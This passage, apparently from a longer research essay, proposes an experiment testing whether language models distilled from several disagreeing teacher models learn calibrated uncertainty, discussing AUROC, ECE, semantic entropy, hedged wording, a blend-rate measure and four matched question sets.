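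Ties also affected their comparison of five confidence measures. They plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected and compared the areas under the curves. Agreement among four sampled answers ranked first when they joined the points for the few available thresholds with straight lines, and last when they used steps. Steps are correct because a developer can use only the available thresholds. Weighting each possible digit of the stated confidence by its token probability broke most of the ties, producing at least 630 different values on each dataset.

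When a model gives nearly all its answers the same confidence, AUROC depends on the few that differ. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes small models that gave 87% to 97% of their answers the maximum confidence. Their AUROCs, between 0.53 and 0.68, depended on the remaining 3% to 13%.

AUROC also changes with accuracy. Suppose the student with 90% or 50% confidence improves to 80% accuracy on the hard half, and its confidence there rises to 80%. It remains perfectly calibrated and its Brier score improves to 0.125, but its AUROC falls to 0.60 because its questions now differ less in difficulty. Near 100% accuracy, there are too few errors to calculate an AUROC, and *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) leaves such cases out. Comparing two students' AUROCs is therefore safest when their accuracy is similar.

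Binning can also make a perfectly calibrated student look miscalibrated, because chance moves the accuracy of each bin. If such a student gave 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE would average about 0.03. With 100 answers it would average about 0.10. A perfectly calibrated student that gave 70% confidence to all 1,000 answers would fill only one bin, and its measured ECE would average about 0.01. The less informative student would therefore tend to look better calibrated. Dai and colleagues found a similar effect in a related measure, which was above zero even for the exact true probabilities. A researcher can estimate the size of the effect by simulating perfectly calibrated answers with the same confidences.

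### A proposed experiment

A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on five kinds of training text. The design below is a proposal.

| Source of the training text | Answers per question | What a comparison with "five teachers, one answer each" would show |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher, one answer | 1 | The combined effect of more answers and more teachers |
| One teacher, five sampled answers | 5 | The effect of using different teachers |
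| Five teachers, one answer each | 5 | – |
| Five teachers, one merged answer | 1 | The effect of keeping the disagreement |
| One teacher, one answer, label smoothing | 1 | Whether disagreement does more than soften the targets |

All groups should train on the same questions, but students that see one answer per question then have only a fifth as much text as students that see five. The researcher could repeat each answer five times, which encourages memorisation, or use five times as many questions, which teaches more facts. Neither version matches the five-answer group perfectly, so it would be best to train both.

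The researcher should use each of the five teachers in turn as the single teacher, so that the single-teacher students learn from answers that are, on average, as accurate as those from all five. Merged answers are usually more accurate than this because merging removes some errors. To match the accuracy, the researcher could add a second version of the merged-answer group, replacing some right answers with the teachers' wrong ones until the accuracy is equal.

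All teachers should sample their answers at the same temperature, since greedy decoding would hide their uncertainty. The researcher should choose the label-smoothing parameter α so that students trained with label smoothing are as uncertain on average as the students of five teachers. The comparison then tests whether students are more uncertain on the questions they are more likely to get wrong.

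The experiment should stop after fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, because later training could hide the teachers' effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that the original Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on written answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers.

Each group also needs several runs with different random seeds. With one run per teacher, the five groups require 25 students, not counting the second versions. *Bigger or Cheaper?* resamples its test results 2,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. These intervals show how much a result depends on the choice of questions, but measuring the effect of the seed requires repeated training.

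The researcher should evaluate every student before and after temperature scaling, using separate questions with known answers to choose the temperature. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) applies such a correction to free-form answers. If the advantage of five teachers disappears after scaling, they had mainly lowered the student's overall confidence, which adjusting the temperature alone could have done.

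### Measuring the student's uncertainty

Different ways of obtaining a model's confidence can give different results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 91% of 99 trivia questions correctly. The confidence it stated with its answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029. Separate estimates of the probability that each answer was true, made after the model answered, averaged only 78% and had an ECE of 0.133. The experiment therefore needs a separate measure for each way the model can express uncertainty.

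**Token probabilities** are easiest to compare on multiple-choice questions, where one letter stands for a whole answer. In free text they can mislead, because an answer's opening words may already determine the date it gives. All groups need to answer in the same format, because format can affect calibration. Adding answer options greatly reduced GPT-4o's ECE on hard questions, but on the easier TriviaQA, Chhikara found that ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 even though accuracy rose from 90% to 96%.

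**The spread of meanings** is a better measure for free text, because it ignores differences in phrasing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to calculate it as semantic entropy. The researcher samples K answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ pₘ log pₘ, where pₘ = nₘ/K

and nₘ is the number of answers in group m. *HalluScan* (2026) uses this version, which needs only counts. If seven of ten answers say 1912 and three say 1915, the semantic entropy is 0.61, however the student words them. If all ten agree on the date, it is zero.

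Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether each pair of answers matches, and puts answers linked by a chain of matches in the same group. A lenient judge might match "1912" with "about 1913" and "about 1913" with "1915", which would put 1912 and 1915 in the same group even though they are rival dates.

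Using few samples also makes the spread look smaller than it is. If a student gives one date 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its entropy is 0.61 nats, but the average estimate from ten samples is 0.56. All groups therefore need the same number of samples. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 per question at a temperature of 1.

Sampling at that temperature would be unfair to students trained with label smoothing. With α = 0.1, a student that fits its smoothed targets perfectly picks a random token about 10% of the time, so about 65% of its ten-token answers would contain at least one. The judge could count the resulting nonsense as disagreement. Excluding very improbable tokens in every group would reduce this problem.

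Semantic entropy does not measure calibration, because computing it doesn't involve checking whether the answers are right. To measure calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues treat the largest group's share of the sampled answers as the model's confidence and check whether that group's answer is right. This can make a model look underconfident. When base models (models without instruction tuning) reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of samples gave it. A user who asks once gets a single sample, so the researcher should also compare each sampled answer's share with how often answers with that share are right.

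The test should also compare the student's answer distribution with the teachers' answers, not just with the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text calibrates a model's answers, grouped by meaning, if the model can predict before it starts writing how often it will give each answer. Their theory concerns calibration to the kind of text the model trained on, which for a student is the teachers' answers. The student may therefore be well calibrated to its teachers even where they are wrong.

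**Wording** is all that most users see. Yona and colleagues score the faithfulness of a claim as

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|,

where confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. If a student flatly says 1912 and 30% of its other answers contradict this, the score is 0.7. They sort the answers into ten levels of confidence and average the levels equally, so that the most common level doesn't dominate. A student that never hedges scores 0.5 if its confidence covers the whole range. With an ordinary prompt, all the models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best result with any prompt was 0.70.

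Fine-tuning can improve this score. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from a model and added a hedge based on how consistent they were, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% consistency and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. Training on these answers raised the score of one model with 13 billion parameters from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The hedges reflected how much the model's own answers varied, so they would not show whether a student had learned its teachers' disagreement.

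The average can mislead if some levels of confidence are empty. For example, a student that never hedges and whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% scores about 0.75 if the researcher skips the empty levels. The score also compares the student only with itself, so it doesn't measure whether the student kept its teachers' disagreement.

A fairer test would convert the model's wording into a probability for each date and compare those probabilities with the share of teachers who gave each date. If seven teachers said 1912 and three said 1915, the total variation distance would be 0.3 for a flat "1912" and close to zero for "probably 1912, but possibly 1915". The conversion depends on how readers interpret hedges, so the researcher should check it against human judgements.

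Students that decline to answer can also distort the comparison. In Yona and colleagues' tests, the share of questions that models declined rose from about 1% to 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, and the score excluded these questions. Asking models to state their confidence can also change their answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, most of the models answered 59% to 76% of questions correctly when they gave their confidence as a number, but only 0.2% to 4.2% when one prompt asked them to choose from ten confidence categories.

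### Comparing the student with its teachers

If a student has learned from its teachers' disagreement, it should be less certain on new questions they disagree on. The researcher can also ask the teachers the test questions, calculate the semantic entropy of their combined answers to each question, and correlate it with that of the student's answers.

If learning from several teachers helped, the correlation should be higher for students of five teachers than for the other groups. A positive correlation alone is not enough, because some questions are hard for all models. In Cui and Pei's experiment, a student that had never seen the teacher's answers followed the teacher's variation more closely than the students that had. Five answers give only a rough measure of disagreement. If half of the variation in that measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will be measured as about 0.42. Sampling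 each teacher several times would reduce the noise from individual samples.

The blend rate is the share of a student's answers that state, without a hedge, a combination of claims that no single teacher made. The researcher could measure it in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from each teacher.
2. Split the student's answer into claims, such as the city and the year.
3. Have a judge check which teachers support each claim and which contradict it.
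4. Count the answer as a blend if each claim has a supporter but every teacher contradicts part of the answer, or if it gives a value between the teachers' values that none of them gave.

If one teacher's answer is "Lyon, 1912" and another's is "Lille, 1915", "Lyon, 1915" is a blend, while "Paris, 1940" is an invention because neither part appears in any teacher's answer and the year is outside their range. Requiring a contradiction keeps the researcher from counting an answer that only adds a detail found in one teacher's answer and missing from another's.

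This measure needs many judgements, so errors accumulate. In Eikema and colleagues' check, GPT-5 correctly identified whether two answers contradicted each other 92% of the time. If an answer needs ten such judgements and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only 43% of the time. Students of one teacher never saw the other teachers' answers, so apparent blends in their answers are mostly coincidences or judging errors. Their rate of apparent blends is the baseline, and the effect of several teachers is the increase above it.

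The blend rate does not show whether a blend is correct, so the researcher has to check accuracy separately. The blend rate is still needed because calibration measures can miss blends altogether, as in the example of the student that mixed two teachers' cities and years.

### Four sets of test questions

A student's confidence has to be judged against the reason its teachers agree or disagree. The test therefore needs four sets of questions that the students did not train on:

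- questions on which the teachers agree and are right
- questions on which they agree and are wrong
- questions with one right answer on which they disagree through ignorance
- ambiguous questions on which they disagree

A researcher could build these question sets from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which contains 539 questions in three matched versions. One version has a single right answer, another has several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacks the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked them. The researcher would put all three versions to the teachers and sort the questions by how the teachers answered. Because the versions share a topic, differences between the sets would be less likely to come from the subject matter.

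Tests should separate questions with several right answers from questions that lack context, because across 16 measures and five models, the first kind raised the estimated uncertainty and the second lowered it. Both made the measures worse at identifying bad answers. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 when the test mixed single-answer questions with ones that lacked context. The score for the models' stated confidence fell further, from 0.61 to 0.26 and 0.42 respectively. *MAQA* (2024) also found that questions with several right answers reduced AUROC much more than ambiguous questions from an older dataset did.

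Measuring disagreement between different models does not solve this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs Fails under Ambiguity* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several measures could identify the questions on which a model's answer distribution was furthest from the true one. Disagreement among three models from different companies scored 0.85 to 0.87 on questions with one answer, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on a set of questions with several answers, where chance is 0.50. So if a student's uncertainty matches its teachers' disagreement on ambiguous questions, that does not show that the student is more uncertain where its own knowledge is weak.

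Their true distributions are estimates based on how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the estimates are 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. Both names are right, so a student model that gives each equally often has made no factual mistake.

Researchers can use simulated cases to avoid estimating the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues generate short descriptions of imaginary papers, companies and AI agents, and withhold some of the facts that determine the outcome. They can then calculate the exact probability, such as an 86% chance that a journal accepts a certain paper. In the proposed experiment, each teacher could learn from a different set of past cases. The hidden facts would create a known amount of ambiguity, and any remaining error in a teacher's probabilities would reflect ignorance. These cases could not test for blends because the outcomes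 are all yes or no.

A student that copies its teachers is always right on one of the two sets where the teachers agree and always wrong on the other. AUROC is therefore undefined on both sets, and ECE on the wrong set is just the student's mean confidence. The researcher should report mean confidence for each of these sets and calculate ECE and AUROC on all the questions with one right answer together, weighting each set by how common such questions are in ordinary use. Without this weighting, the number of shared errors the researcher chose to include would largely determine how overconfident the students appear.

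### What the results would mean

The table shows the results that would support three explanations of how five teachers affected their student, compared with the students of one teacher.

| Result | Honest uncertainty | Confident blending | Mere softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence where teachers agree | About the same | About the same | Lower |
| Confidence where they split through ignorance | Much lower | Still high | Lower, as on other questions |
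| Answers to ambiguous questions | Give the main alternatives | Merge them without a hedge | Rarely mention them |
| Correlation with teachers' disagreement | Higher | Little changed | Little changed |
| AUROC after temperature scaling | Higher | Little changed | Little changed |
| Blend rate | Near the baseline | Above the baseline | Near the baseline |

When the teachers all get a question wrong, their answers contain no sign of doubt for a student to learn, so honest uncertainty would not reduce the student's confidence on that question. If its confidence falls by similar amounts on these questions and on the ones the teachers all got right, training has probably made the student less confident in general.

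The clearest evidence would be a larger difference in confidence between questions where the teachers agree and questions where they split. Suppose students of one teacher average 90% confidence on the first kind and 85% on the second. If students of five teachers average 88% and 62%, the difference has grown from 5 to 26 percentage points. If they average 75% and 70%, they are less confident everywhere and the difference is still 5 points. A general drop in confidence is rarely the same size on every question, so it can also change the difference. The researcher should therefore compare the differences again after temperature scaling, and against the students trained with label smoothing.

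If five samples from one teacher produce the same improvement as five teachers, the benefit comes from training on several answers, and the developer doesn't need different models. If only the five different teachers produce it, their variety matters. The results from the merged answers would then show whether the improvement depends on the disagreement itself or just on the teachers' combined knowledge.

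The most likely result may be mixed. Students of five teachers could give rival dates in roughly the right proportions, so their semantic entropy would follow the teachers' disagreement. But they could still state each date too confidently, because none of the five kinds of training text describes the disagreement. A sixth group, trained on reports such as "Most accounts give 1912, but some give 1915", would test whether a student can learn to express the disagreement in a single answer. The researcher would also have to check how often this group invents a rival answer when the teachers agreed.
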